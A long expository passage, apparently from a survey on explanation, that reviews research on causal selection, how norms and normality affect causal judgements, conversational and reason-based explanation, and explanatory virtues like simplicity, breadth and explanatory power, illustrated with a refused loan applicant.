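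Some of the conditions can also be justified by what explanations are for, which is the kind of justification Lombrozo looks for. Hempel valued explanations because they help us to anticipate and control events, and Woodward ties explanation to manipulation. An applicant who wants a different decision next time needs to know what the decision depends on, even if she would find the story about the missed payment more satisfying. But such a norm applies only to people who share the purpose. It doesn't apply to a sailor who only wants to know whether to stay in port, because a barometer is enough for that.

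## Which causes do people cite when they explain something?

On Woodward's interventionist account, the refused applicant's income and her debt both explain the refusal, because a change to either would have changed her score. But a lender explaining the decision in one sentence will probably mention only the debt. Psychologists call this *causal selection*, picking one or a few of an event's many causes as "the" cause. Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, take the example of two cars that crash at a junction after one driver runs a red light. The crash depended on both drivers crossing, on neither having met traffic earlier and on somebody having invented the car, but people say that the driver who ran the red light caused it.

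Philosophers have mostly set aside the habit of singling out one cause. John Stuart Mill held that the real cause is the whole set of conditions, and that we have no right to call just one of them the cause. David Lewis, who analysed causation in terms of what would have happened otherwise, wrote of causal selection: "I have nothing to say about these principles of invidious discrimination." Hitchcock and Knobe (2009), in *Cause and Norm*, quote both and disagree. Someone who knows how each event in a story depends on the others can already predict outcomes and answer every what-if question, so people who still ask for "the" cause must want something else.

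### Why this rather than that?

The question itself rules out some causes. If someone asks why the forest burned today rather than yesterday, oxygen doesn't answer the question, since it was there on both days. Van Fraassen makes this point with his idea of a contrast class, the set of alternatives that a question compares.

Experiments support this. In *Contextual utility affects the perceived quality of explanations*, Vasilyeva, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2017) cite studies by Ann McGill (1989) and by Denis Hilton and Hans-Peter Erb (1996) in which a new contrast changed both the explanations people gave and how they rated other people's explanations. They add that the people in those studies were, in effect, answering different questions.

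Their own experiment kept the question the same and varied what people needed the answer for. The 412 participants read about invented organisms and objects, such as the glenta, a microorganism whose light-seeking receptors make it rise to the surface of the ocean by day. Rising helps it replenish its oxygen. Some participants expected to make predictions about new organisms from their internal parts, and others from their needs. On a scale from 1 to 9, the first group rated explanations that cited parts 7.44 on average, and the second group rated them 6.64. For explanations that cited a function, such as replenishing oxygen, the averages were 6.57 and 7.49. The purpose therefore affected the ratings of answers to the same question, but by less than a point.

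In ordinary talk, people often leave the contrast out, so the listener has to supply one. An obvious candidate is what normally happens.

### Departures from the normal

Hitchcock and Knobe's main example is an experiment that Knobe and a colleague published in 2008. In its scenario, a receptionist in a philosophy department keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them and professors are supposed to buy their own, but both groups take them. One Monday an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen. Later the receptionist has to write down an important message and finds no pens left. There would have been no problem if either person had left their pen on the desk. Yet on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), participants gave an average of 5.2 to the statement that Professor Smith caused the problem, while other participants gave an average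 of 2.8 to the same statement about the assistant.

The professor broke a *prescriptive norm*, a standard for what people ought to do. He did not break a *statistical norm*, which is a matter of what usually happens, since professors in this department take pens all the time. *Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) describes two variations on the story. In one, the department lets professors take pens as well, and participants were then less inclined to say that the professor caused the problem. In the other, professors always take pens although they shouldn't, and assistants never do although they may. Most participants still picked the professor, so here the rule influenced their judgements more than the frequency did.

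Statistical norms also affect which causes people cite. We say a match caused a forest fire and don't mention the oxygen, partly because the air always contains oxygen. If people constantly struck matches in a place where oxygen was rarely present, and a fire started only when it was, we would probably blame the oxygen.

Hitchcock and Knobe explain both effects by the alternatives that people imagine. When something abnormal happens, we readily imagine something more normal happening instead. We rarely do the opposite, so we may never imagine that the assistant left the pen alone. In a study by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, a Mr Jones dies on his way home from work when a truck runs a red light. Some participants read that he had left early that day, and others that he had taken a scenic route instead of his usual one. Asked to finish the sentence "If only…", the first group tended to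 wish that he had left at the regular time, and the second that he had taken the regular route. On Hitchcock and Knobe's account, people call an event a cause if the outcome changes when they replace that event with a more normal one.

A simpler explanation is that people are assigning blame. The professor did something wrong, so they hold him responsible and express this by calling him the cause. Hitchcock and Knobe tested this with two stories in which somebody or something breaks a norm but nobody deserves blame for the outcome. They gave the stories to 3,422 people, 327 of whom were philosophy professors or had doctorates in philosophy.

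In the first story, a patient can get a drug only if a pharmacist and a doctor both sign a form. The pharmacist signs properly. The doctor signs although hospital policy forbids this use of the drug, and the patient recovers with no ill effects. On average, participants rated the claim that the doctor's decision caused the recovery at 3.9, and the same claim about the pharmacist at 2.5. In the second story, a machine short-circuits if a black wire and a red wire touch the battery at the same time, and only the black wire is supposed to touch it. The red wire was rated 4.9 and the black wire 2.7. The philosophers showed the same pattern in both stories, which makes it less likely that the other participants had simply confused causing something with being to blame for it.

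The wire case is better evidence because it makes no sense to blame a wire and the gap between the ratings is large. The doctor's average rating of 3.9 is just below the middle of the scale, so participants on average slightly disagreed that he caused the recovery, though less than they disagreed that the pharmacist did.

Norms also help explain why people cite some omissions as causes and not others. In another of Knobe's studies, Lauren's job in a factory is to oil the machines, and Jane's is not. Lauren forgets to oil a machine, nobody else oils it, and it breaks down. On a scale from 0 to 6, participants gave 3.34 to the statement that Lauren caused the breakdown and 0.37 to the statement that Jane did.

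### Putting a number on it

Icard and colleagues turned the idea about imagined alternatives into a formula. Suppose that a factor C and an outcome E both occurred. People imagine the situation again, sometimes with C and sometimes without it. When they imagine it without C, they check whether C was *necessary*, that is, whether E would have failed to happen with everything else as it was. When they imagine it with C, they check whether C was *sufficient*, that is, whether it would have brought about E even if other things had been a little different. The strength of C as a cause is the average result of these checks:

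strength of C = P(C absent) × necessity + P(C present) × sufficiency

The probabilities stand for how often people imagine each case. Icard and colleagues take this frequency to depend on how normal C is, both statistically and prescriptively.

One of their stories concerns a professor who can get new computers only if two committees approve her application. Suppose that the budget committee approves one application in ten and the IT committee nine in ten, and that this time both approve. Each approval was necessary, since without it she would have got nothing, so both have a necessity of 1. The budget committee's approval is sufficient whenever the IT committee approves too, which has a probability of 0.9. The IT committee's approval is sufficient only if the budget committee also approves, which has a probability of 0.1. Therefore:

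- budget committee: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99
- IT committee: 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19

The rare approval comes out as much the stronger cause. Now change the rules so that one approval is enough, and suppose again that both committees approve. Neither approval was necessary, because the other would have done the job, and each was fully sufficient:

- budget committee: 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1
- IT committee: 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

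The order has reversed, and the *common* approval is now the stronger cause.

The formula also accounts for an effect that a team including Kominsky and Knobe had found earlier. In one version of their experiment, Alex wins a game if his coin lands heads and his two dice total more than 2, which they almost always do. In the other, the dice must total more than 11, which requires a double six. He gets heads and a double six in both versions. People were less inclined to say that he won because of the coin flip when the dice roll he needed was unlikely, although the odds of heads were the same. The formula gives the coin 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 35/36, or about 0.99, in the first version and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/36, or about 0.51, in the second. If either success is enough to win, the formula gives the coin 0.5 regardless of the total the dice need, and the experimenters found no difference in that case.

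Icard and colleagues knew of these results when they built the formula, so the fit is not much of a test. The reversal was new. They tested it in two experiments, each with four stories. In one story from the first experiment, a motion detector goes off when Billy and Suzy are both in a room, or, in another version, when at least one of them is. Billy is either supposed to be there or not. In the second experiment the factor in question was probable or improbable instead of permitted or forbidden. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that this factor caused the outcome:

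| The factor was | Both factors needed | Either factor enough |
|---|---|---|
| forbidden | 5.61 | 3.25 |
| permitted | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| improbable | 5.58 | 3.89 |
| probable | 4.58 | 4.67 |

All four comparisons went the way the formula predicts. Blame can't easily explain the right-hand column, because people called Billy less of a cause when he broke the rules, even though that made him more blameworthy. Blame may still affect the ratings. In the one story of the first experiment that ended well, breaking a norm raised the rating less than in the other stories, perhaps because people don't like to credit a wrongdoer with a good result.

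The reversal is modest, at less than one point on a seven-point scale. In the second experiment, Icard and colleagues excluded 110 of their 480 participants for failing comprehension questions about the story. They also acknowledge that the experiments, which tested only the direction of each effect, could not show that people go through the imagined cases one by one.

### How well the judgements fit

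Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation*, varied the probabilities in a casino game in small steps to find out how people's causal ratings changed. In the game, Joe draws one ball from each of two boxes without looking, and wins a dollar if he gets a green ball from the left box and a blue one from the right. He draws both and wins. The proportion of green balls ranged from 10 to 100 percent across ten levels, as did the proportion of blue balls, which gave a hundred versions of the game. In the first experiment, 999 people made nearly 5,000 ratings of how far drawing the green ball caused the win. A second experiment used a game in which either ball was enough to win.

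Rarity made people rate the green ball as more of a cause when both balls were necessary, and as less of a cause when either was enough. This agrees with Icard and colleagues. But in the second game, people also gave the green ball more credit when a blue ball had been unlikely. According to the formula, this should make no difference, because when either ball is enough, the green ball's strength is the probability of drawing it. The ratings also followed curves that, according to Morris and colleagues, no existing theory described well.

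Quillien and Lucas offer a different calculation. They too assume that people imagine other ways things could have gone, but they think that people stay close to what actually happened. Suppose that Alice draws a green ball and a blue ball when both colours are rare. If she imagined other rounds purely by their probability, she would mostly imagine drawing two black balls, which seems an odd way to think about how *this* round might have gone. So their model has a stability parameter, *s*. With probability *s*, the imagined round keeps the ball that she really drew, and otherwise it uses the true odds:

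chance of imagining green = *s* + (1 − *s*) × P(green)

With *s* at 0.5 and one green ball in ten, this is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. In simple cases, the green ball's strength as a cause is the correlation between drawing it and winning across all the imagined rounds.

With *s* at 0.73, the value that best fitted the new experiments, this model gives the budget committee about 0.95 and the IT committee about 0.28 if the professor needs both approvals. If one is enough, it gives them about 0.14 and 0.49. The order is the same as before in both cases. But in this model the strength of one approval depends on the probability of the other even when either is enough, and in the direction that Morris and colleagues found.

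Quillien and Lucas compared the two models on nine earlier data sets. In one, people judged how much each state that Joe Biden won in 2020 had caused him to win the presidency. Their own model fit all nine well, but they concede that the necessity-and-sufficiency formula also fits well and that the old data were not enough to choose between the models. They therefore ran four new experiments, most of them on situations with three or more possible causes, and report that their model fits the ratings better. Another advantage is that it builds on an earlier model of how people answer "what if" questions, developed by Lucas and another colleague, which had already predicted people's answers in many experiments.

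Researchers have not settled which model best describes how people select causes. *Assessing alternative models of counterfactual reasoning* (2026) describes an experiment in which causes made their effects more likely without guaranteeing them, and some causes were further back in the chain than others. The Exogenous Sampler, a new model that specifies the mental steps involved, did as well as the leading models, but every model failed in some respect. *Plural Causes* questions the assumption that people choose between single factors. For example, if you get a stomach ache whenever you eat two puddings, and you have just eaten chocolate cake and blueberry pie, you would naturally blame the cake and the pie together.

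In all these models, people judge a cause by comparing what happened with what might have happened, and what is normal affects the comparison. The models cover only what happens after people have worked out which factors made a difference, and participants in the experiments are usually told how the system works. *Counterfactual Simulation in Causal Cognition* points out that the written stories often state what would have happened otherwise. Outside the laboratory, people have to work that out for themselves, and they can get it wrong.

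### What the listener already knows

Explaining something to somebody differs from rating a statement. Hilton argued in 1990 that an explanation is part of a conversation and follows the rules of conversation. He took these rules from the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that speakers should be truthful, relevant and clear, and should say as much as the listener needs but no more. On this view, the speaker first works out why something happened and then chooses the part that fills the gap in the listener's knowledge.

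This often gives the same result as abnormality. A firefighter explaining a forest fire doesn't mention oxygen, because listeners already know that air contains it. The two accounts give different results when the listener already knows about the abnormal factor. Suppose a hiker saw the match fall and wants to know why it started a fire when dropped matches usually go out. "Because someone dropped a match" would be true but would tell the hiker nothing new, so the firefighter will say that it hasn't rained for two months.

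Miller's survey describes an experiment by the psychologist Ben Slugoski and colleagues. Participants read a report about George, whom the police had charged with assault after a fight at school. The report described both George and the circumstances of the fight. Participants then explained the assault to someone who, they believed, already knew about George, about the circumstances, or about neither. They tended to cite whatever they thought the listener did not know.

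Some philosophers and psychologists have tried to explain the abnormality effects in this way too. Participants in the pen study may have thought it true that the assistant caused the problem, but misleading to say so, because it would suggest that she had done something wrong. The reversal makes this unlikely to be the full account. Icard and colleagues argue that if conversation explained the results, a norm violation should either raise the ratings in every story or have no effect. Still, both processes can operate in the same explanation, with speakers identifying a cause partly by what is normal and then deciding whether to mention it partly by what the listener knows.

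### Reasons for what people do

Professor Smith's taking a pen may explain why the receptionist had none. To explain why he took it, most people would say something like "He needed one and thought nobody would mind." The psychologist Bertram Malle found that people explain intentional acts differently from everything else, mostly by citing *reasons*, which are the beliefs and desires on which the person based the decision to act. For unintended behaviour, such as sneezing or tripping on a stair, they cite causes, much as they would for a forest fire.

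A person's reason can explain what they did even if the belief behind it was false. "He took an umbrella because he thought it would rain" can be a good explanation on a dry day, because it requires only that he had the belief and acted on it. An explanation that cites another kind of cause, such as "The road is wet because it rained", fails if it didn't rain.

Malle also found that people sometimes explain an intentional act by citing what led the person to have their reasons ("She grew up in a family of doctors") instead of the reasons themselves. If the act was difficult, they may explain how the person managed it ("She finished the marathon because she had trained all year"), which doesn't explain why she wanted to. Malle, Knobe and another colleague found that people cite reasons more often for their own acts than for the acts of others.

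### The refused applicant

Typical applicants at the lender earn 40 and owe 5. Suppose that one in ten owes 15 instead and, independently, one in ten earns 60. The model then refuses only applicants who earn 40 and owe 15, as ours does. She would have scored 30 if she had owed 5, or if she had earned 60. Her debt and income are related to the refusal in the same way as the two committees' approvals were to the computers, so the formula gives her debt a strength of 0.99 and her income 0.19. We would therefore expect people who know how the model works to cite the debt, even though a higher income would also have prevented the refusal.

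Which cause people cite depends on facts about other applicants. If nine in ten owed 15 and only one in ten earned as little as 40, people would cite her income instead of her debt. The model would still calculate her score in the same way, get the same result and refuse her.

The pattern changes again for a second applicant, who scores −10 with an income of 20 and a debt of 15. Either her income or her debt would have been enough for a refusal, even if the other had been typical. Here the formula ranks the more common of the two higher. But a lender who cited only that one would mislead her, because correcting it would not get her the loan. In her case, and perhaps in the first, it would be more natural to cite both causes together, as *Plural Causes* proposes, and say that her debt is too high for her income.

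What the first applicant already knows also matters. She knows that she owes 15,000 euros. If she also knows that this is unusual, "because of your debt" may tell her very little. A considerate clerk would then say that the model counts each thousand of debt twice as heavily as each thousand of income. She may also be asking for a reason, since "Why did you refuse me?" sounds like a question about an intentional act. A formula has no beliefs or desires, so her score has causes but no reasons. The people who decided to count debt double did have reasons, and a clerk who says that heavy borrowers default more often is giving one of them.

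Models of causal selection predict which of the real causes people will pick once they know what those causes are. She has never seen the formula, so the false reply about the missed payment could still mislead her.

None of the philosophical models, in its basic form, predicts that people will cite the debt. Hempel's derivation needs both of the applicant's figures as premises. On Salmon's statistical model, both figures change the probability of refusal, and on his later model, both feed into the process that produced it. Kitcher's argument pattern would have a blank for each figure. On Woodward's account, an intervention on either figure would change the outcome. Van Fraassen's theory comes closest, since only the debt distinguishes her from a typical applicant. But his theory takes the contrast from the context and does not predict that people will compare her with typical applicants.

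## What makes an explanation satisfying, and when does satisfaction mislead?

An explanation can cite a real cause and still fail to satisfy anyone. Philosophers and psychologists use the term *explanatory virtue* for a feature, such as simplicity or breadth, that people count in an explanation's favour. In 2012 the Edge Foundation asked scientists, writers and artists for their favourite deep, elegant or beautiful explanation. Lombrozo's *Explanatory Preferences Shape Learning and Inference* reports that the nearly 200 replies were full of praise for simplicity. Newton told scientists to admit no more causes than are true and sufficient, because he thought nature was simple. If he was right, people who prefer simple explanations will tend to end up with true ones.

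### One cause or two

In an experiment that Read and Marcus-Newhall published in 1993, people considered why a woman named Cheryl had been feeling sick and tired and had put on weight. They strongly preferred the explanation that she was pregnant to one in which she had a stomach virus and mononucleosis and had stopped exercising. This doesn't yet show that they value simplicity, because three separate causes are probably also less likely than one.

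Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, invented diseases and told people how common each one was, to separate simplicity from probability. Her participants were students who played doctors on the planet Zorg, where an alien called Treda has sore minttels and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome always causes both symptoms, Morad's disease always causes only the soreness, and a Humel infection always causes only the spots. When the students were not told how common the diseases were, 96 percent chose Tritchet's syndrome as the most satisfying explanation.

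In a second experiment, 144 students also learned how many of Zorg's 750 aliens had each disease. Tritchet's syndrome affected 50 of them in every version, while the numbers for the other two diseases varied. For example, if 268 aliens have one of these and 280 have the other, and the diseases are independent, about 268 × 280 / 750 = 100 aliens have both. Treda is then twice as likely to have the pair as to have Tritchet's syndrome. These are the results for five of the eight versions:

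| Aliens with the single disease | Aliens with both other diseases | Students who chose the single disease |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 94% |
| 50 | 56 | 89% |
| 50 | 73 | 61% |
| 50 | 100 | 67% |
| 50 | 504 | 39% |

Two-thirds of the students still chose the single disease when the pair was twice as likely. Lombrozo expressed this preference as a *prior probability*, the probability someone gives a hypothesis before looking at the evidence. As a group, the students behaved as if one disease were about four times as likely as two to begin with. In the fourth row, combining these 4 to 1 odds for the single disease with the 2 to 1 odds for the pair leaves 2 to 1 odds for the single disease, or 67 percent, which matches the share of students who chose it. These estimates are rough because each version had only 18 students.

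Most of the students knew how to do the calculation, since 69 percent solved a problem that required combining two probabilities. But the preference for one disease largely disappeared when Lombrozo did the calculation for them. Of the students who read that about 73 aliens had both diseases, only 17 percent chose the single disease, compared with 61 percent of those who had to work this out themselves. Asking for the "most likely" explanation instead of the "most satisfying" one made less difference, with 46 percent choosing the single disease. People seem to rely on simplicity mainly when they don't have a clear idea of the probabilities.

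Students who chose the single disease when it was the less likely explanation also tended to remember it as more common than it was. In a third experiment, 108 students saw pictures of aliens taking tests for each disease and later estimated how common the diseases were. About 7 percent of the aliens had the single disease. When having two diseases was twice as likely as having the single one, students who had still chosen the single disease estimated its frequency at 19 percent on average, while the others estimated it at 8 percent. When having two diseases was ten times as likely, the averages were 29 and 10 percent. The second difference is not statistically significant by itself, but the effect is clear when the two groups are combined. The students did not overestimate the other two diseases in this way.

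### Counting what is left unexplained

There is more than one way to count causes. Suppose that Billy is tired and losing weight because he has insomnia and a poor appetite. He may have developed these problems separately, or depression may have caused both. The explanation that includes depression cites three causes instead of two but leaves only one unexplained. Pacer and Lombrozo call unexplained causes *root causes*. In *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, they tested whether people count only these or all the causes.

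Thirty-six people made a similar choice about alien diseases. Of those who could choose an explanation with three causes and one root, 83 percent did. Other participants saw a simple chain, in which one disease could cause a second, which caused the symptoms. Adding the earlier disease made the explanation longer without changing the number of roots, and 44 percent chose the longer version, not significantly different from an even split. People therefore seem to care about the number of roots, not the total number of causes. Friedman likewise valued theories that leave fewer facts unexplained.

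A second experiment tested whether the first participants had just assumed that two diseases rarely occur together by chance. This time, 291 people first saw the diagnoses of 120 aliens, which showed how often each combination occurred. They still chose the explanation with one root more often than the frequencies justified, as if it had a prior probability of 0.69.

A third experiment, with 168 people, tested whether people chose the simple explanation because they misremembered the numbers, or whether choosing it affected what they remembered. Some participants explained Treda's symptoms before estimating the frequencies, and others estimated first. Participants who chose the one-root explanation when the evidence didn't favour it made larger errors in their estimates if they had explained first. So committing to an explanation can distort a person's memory of the evidence for it, which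 makes the mistake harder to discover.

Pacer and Lombrozo excluded roughly half of their recruits for failing comprehension checks, so the results come from unusually careful readers. Very few of these readers mentioned simplicity when explaining their choice. Pacer and Lombrozo suggest that people have this preference because root causes are useful to know, since one can predict many effects from a root cause and change them all by intervening on it. In a fourth experiment, the preference was stronger when the root disease was more likely to produce the diseases that followed from it, which fits this suggestion.

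The same preference could mislead the refused loan applicant. Suppose the lender refused her because of her debt, and a phone company turned her down the same week because she had recently moved house. The two refusals then have two root causes. She may find it more satisfying to explain both by a single missed payment, although neither company looked at her payments.

### Breadth and untested predictions

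People don't always prefer the explanation that covers more facts. For example, a patient might have one of two diseases. Vellereum always causes abnormal levels of alanine in the blood, and Pythium always causes abnormal levels of both alanine and valine. The patient's alanine is abnormal, and the valine result has not come back yet. If the diseases are equally common, the patient is equally likely to have either. Yet Khemlani, Sussman and Oppenheimer found that people consistently favour Vellereum, the explanation with the narrower *latent scope*, which is their term for the range of an explanation's untested predictions.

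*From Probability to Consilience* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2020) recounts another question, in which people judged explanations for why Lois painted her nails in the shower. She may be afraid of spilling nail polish on her antique bathroom rug, or she may be obsessive-compulsive. The disorder would also predict many other behaviours that nobody has observed, and people tended to prefer the explanation about the rug.

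Lombrozo describes a proposal, supported by some evidence, that people guess the missing result. Abnormal valine is rare, so they assume the test will come back normal, which would rule out Pythium. In the blood-test case this is a mistake. Once the doctor knows the patient has one of two equally common diseases, the chance of abnormal valine is one half, however rare it is in the general population.

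Looking for a broad explanation can also help or hinder learning. In one study, participants looked at eight invented creatures, four called "glorps" and four called "drents". Body shape correctly classified six of them, and foot shape classified all eight. Participants who had to explain why each creature belonged to its group were more likely to notice the pattern in the feet than those who only described or studied the creatures. In another study, some participants were given categories that fitted no general rule, so they had to memorize individual cases. Among them, those who had to explain learned more slowly and made more mistakes, apparently because they kept looking for a rule.

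### When people prefer more causes

The results are different for explanations that people write for each other. Psychologists collected 24 of these from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum, on questions about history, public health, law and social policy. They asked 235 people to rate one explanation each. Explanations rated as more complex also got higher ratings for quality, with a correlation of 0.49. The number of root causes correlated even more strongly with quality, at 0.64, although for Zorg, people preferred explanations with fewer root causes.

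These explanations differed in many other ways, so the psychologists controlled the number of causes in a second experiment. One question was why China's population was still growing under the one-child policy. One explanation was that ethnic minorities and rural families had exemptions. Another was that people were living longer and rich couples could afford the fines, and a third combined the first two. Across six such questions, 75 of the 90 participants gave the combined explanations a higher average rating than the separate ones, even though one explanation included a falling death rate when the rate had actually risen slightly. Justin Sulik, Jeroen van Paridon and Gary Lupyan reported in 2023 that functional or mechanistic content, meaning what something is for or how it works, best predicted how satisfying people found an explanation. Explaining this usually takes more words than naming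 a disease.

These findings may not contradict each other, because the tasks differ. In the Zorg task, people have to work out which diseases Treda has, and each extra disease is one more claim that may be false. People who read about China's population mostly seem to take the given causes as true and judge how well they account for the growth.

The cases also differ in how reliably the cause produces the effect. Tritchet's syndrome *always* produces both symptoms, so a second disease can't make them more likely. An exemption for rural families only makes population growth more likely, and longer lives make it more likely still. *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation* (Johnson, Valenti and Keil) treats the two preferences as opposing rules of thumb. It points out that simple explanations generally have a higher prior probability, but complex ones often account for the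 data better. This fits the suggestion that people use simplicity as a clue to probabilities they are unsure of (examined in Vrantsidis and Lombrozo, 2022).

*Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* provides more direct evidence from 544 adults, who each read a simple and a complex explanation. They preferred the simple one most strongly when choosing between one cause and two causes for two independent effects, as on Zorg. The preference was modest when the two causes together produced a single effect, and it reversed under another causal structure.

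Finally, "simple" may mean different things to participants and researchers. Lombrozo counted causes, whereas readers in the Reddit study decided for themselves what "complex" meant. Liquin and Lombrozo (2022), in *Motivated to learn*, suggest that people may call an explanation complex when it contains a lot of information, and that they like having that information. This can't be the whole answer, because the count of root causes in the Reddit study did not depend on the readers' idea of complexity.

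### Measuring explanatory power

The philosophers Jonah Schupbach and Jan Sprenger have proposed a measure of *explanatory power*, which is roughly how much less surprising a hypothesis makes the thing it explains. For a hypothesis h and data d,

power = [p(h|d) − p(h|not d)] / [p(h|d) + p(h|not d)]

Here p(h|d) is the probability of h given that d occurred, and p(h|not d) is its probability given that d did not occur. The measure is 1 if h guarantees d, 0 if h makes no difference to the probability of d, and −1 if h rules d out.

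Suppose that a dog barks on 80 percent of the nights when a burglar comes and on 40 percent of other nights. Last night it barked. If burglars come on half of all nights, the dog barks on 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 of them, and the probability that there was a burglar last night is 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67. If burglars come on only one night in ten, the results change as follows:

| | Burglar on 1 night in 2 | Burglar on 1 night in 10 |
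|---|---|---|
| Probability of barking | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Probability of a burglar, given barking | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| Probability of a burglar, given no barking | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Explanatory power | 0.45 | 0.67 |

A burglar is now much less likely, but would explain the barking better, because barking has become less common and a burglar would still raise its probability to 0.8, a bigger increase than before. So we can't decide what to believe from explanatory power alone. Even an implausible story gets the maximum score of 1 if its truth would have made the facts certain.

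Schupbach tested the measure by drawing balls from one of two urns, whose contents the participants knew, and asking them how well each urn would explain the draws. According to Lombrozo, the measure matched people's judgements better than the alternatives did.

The measure also helps explain why people prefer fewer causes on Zorg but more in everyday life. On Zorg, one disease and two diseases both have a power of 1, because each guarantees the symptoms. The preference for a single disease must therefore come from something else, such as an assumption that diseases are rare. But each additional cause of China's population growth makes that growth more probable, which increases the explanation's power.

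But like Salmon's statistical-relevance model, the measure uses only probabilities, so it can't rule out a falling barometer as an explanation of a storm. It can compare explanations, but we need some other test to establish that they are explanations.

### The virtues as parts of one calculation

Wojtowicz and DeDeo try to fit the virtues into a single calculation. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an explanation E depends on its prior probability multiplied by the probability it gives to the observed facts. If we take logarithms, we can add these quantities instead of multiplying them. Leaving out a constant that is the same for all explanations of the same facts, Wojtowicz and DeDeo write:

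log p(E | facts) = descriptiveness + co-explanation + theoretical values + contextual factors

*Descriptiveness* measures how well the explanation predicts each fact taken separately. *Co-explanation* measures how much better it predicts all the facts together than one would expect from its predictions of the separate facts:

co-explanation = log [p(all the facts | E) / (p(fact 1 | E) × p(fact 2 | E) × …)]

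Suppose you and your neighbour both lose your internet connection in a storm. One explanation is that the wind loosened cables at the two houses independently, with a probability of 0.5 at each house. The other is that the wind cut a line you share, also with a probability of 0.5. The two explanations are equally descriptive, because each gives either failure a probability of 0.5. But the probability of both failures together is 0.25 with loose cables and 0.5 with a shared line. Co-explanation is the log of this joint probability divided by the product of the separate probabilities, so it is log (0.25 / 0.25) = 0 for the loose cables and log (0.5 / 0.25) = log 2 for the shared line.

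The *theoretical values* are virtues that one can assess before seeing the facts. They include simplicity, unification (how much co-explanation one would expect if the explanation were true) and "power" (how much descriptiveness one would expect if it were true). An explanation has power in this sense if it makes definite predictions, which is different from what Schupbach and Sprenger measure. The *contextual factors* are anything else in a person's background knowledge that makes an explanation more or less likely.

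On this account, people go wrong when they give one virtue too much weight. Conspiracy theories connect many apparently unrelated facts, so they have a lot of co-explanation. They also need more and more hidden events to account for contrary evidence, but someone who gives too little weight to simplicity won't count this against them. Wojtowicz and DeDeo acknowledge that some conspiracy theories turn out to be true.

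The account usefully specifies when satisfaction would be a good guide to truth. If people gave every term its proper weight, the explanation they liked best would also be the most probable one. Lombrozo's results fit the account fairly well, because the preference for one disease acted like a constant added to the prior. The results on latent scope fit less well. Wojtowicz and DeDeo count the wider predictions of Lois's disorder as unification, but people seem to treat them as a fault. People could be giving unification a negative weight in such cases, but a theory that allows any weights can fit almost any judgement after the fact, so it needs independent measurements of the weights before it can predict much.

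Other philosophers think that a good explanation deserves more credit than Bayes' rule gives it. Bayes' rule minimizes average inaccuracy in the long run. In computer simulations that Lombrozo cites, rules that take account of how well each hypothesis explains the data did better at being mostly right in the short term. Whether it is reasonable to be guided by explanatory virtues may therefore depend on one's goal.

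### Where satisfaction and truth part

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zippers. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of them worked, and rated their understanding again. The second ratings were lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the *illusion of explanatory depth*, and found that it was stronger for devices than for plain facts, such as the names of capital cities. The participants had a *sense of understanding*, the feeling that one grasps why or how something happens, but when they tried to explain the devices, they found that they knew less than they had thought.

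Other people's explanations can produce the same feeling. Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave experts and non-experts good and bad explanations of psychological phenomena, some with largely irrelevant neuroscience added. The non-experts could generally tell good explanations from bad ones, but the neuroscience made this harder for them because it made the bad ones seem less bad. Later studies found similar effects, and Weisberg and others showed that people also prefer longer explanations and that references to the brain have an effect beyond that of length. Further experiments found that other sciences have the same appeal when people use them to explain something at a more basic level, and that irrelevant mathematics makes a research summary seem better.

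People may have sensible reasons for responding this way. Technical terms often signal expertise, and longer explanations usually contain more information. A reader who can't judge the neuroscience may assume the writer could justify it. That assumption works as long as writers don't add technical language just to impress.

People can also be too willing to accept purposes as explanations. Young children will say that mountains are for climbing. Deborah Kelemen and colleagues found that adults who have to answer quickly tend to accept statements such as "the sun makes light so that plants can photosynthesize". Adults with scientific training accept fewer, but they make the same kind of mistake when rushed. A purpose can be a good explanation of why a corkscrew is spiral, since somebody designed it to pull out corks, but nobody designed the sun to make light.

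Psychologists disagree about why people make these errors. One view is that explaining things by their purpose is a default that people learn to suppress but never lose, so it returns under time pressure. Another is that people use a rule of thumb, taking a thing's good fit with a purpose as evidence that it exists for that purpose. The rule works for corkscrews, which people designed, and for hearts, which natural selection shaped, but it fails for sunlight, which fits the needs of plants because plants evolved to use it.

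### How good a guide is the feeling?

The philosopher J. D. Trout has argued that the sense of understanding is a poor guide to truth and so gives us little reason to accept an explanation. He attributes much of this sense to two well-studied biases. People who know how something turned out overestimate how predictable it was (*hindsight bias*), and people are often more confident in their judgements than they should be (*overconfidence*). Both biases can make a false explanation feel as convincing as a true one.

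The feeling might still have a function. The psychologist Alison Gopnik has compared the satisfaction of finding an explanation to orgasm, since each rewards an activity that has a further benefit. Explaining helps people learn about causes, and sex leads to reproduction. Liquin and Lombrozo distinguish two ways such a reward could work. It could be greatest when people learn the most, or it could just encourage them to look for explanations, whatever their value. They compare it with appetite, which might draw people to the most nutritious food or just make them eat.

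In their first study, 184 adults read answers to questions such as "Why do some stars explode?" and rated them in several ways. The best predictor of satisfaction was how much people thought there was to learn from an answer. With the other ratings held fixed, satisfaction was 0.31 standard deviations higher for each increase of one standard deviation in this rating. Satisfaction was also higher when people felt that they had learned something new, expected to use the information or thought that the answer revealed a general pattern. Ratings of simplicity and breadth made no further difference.

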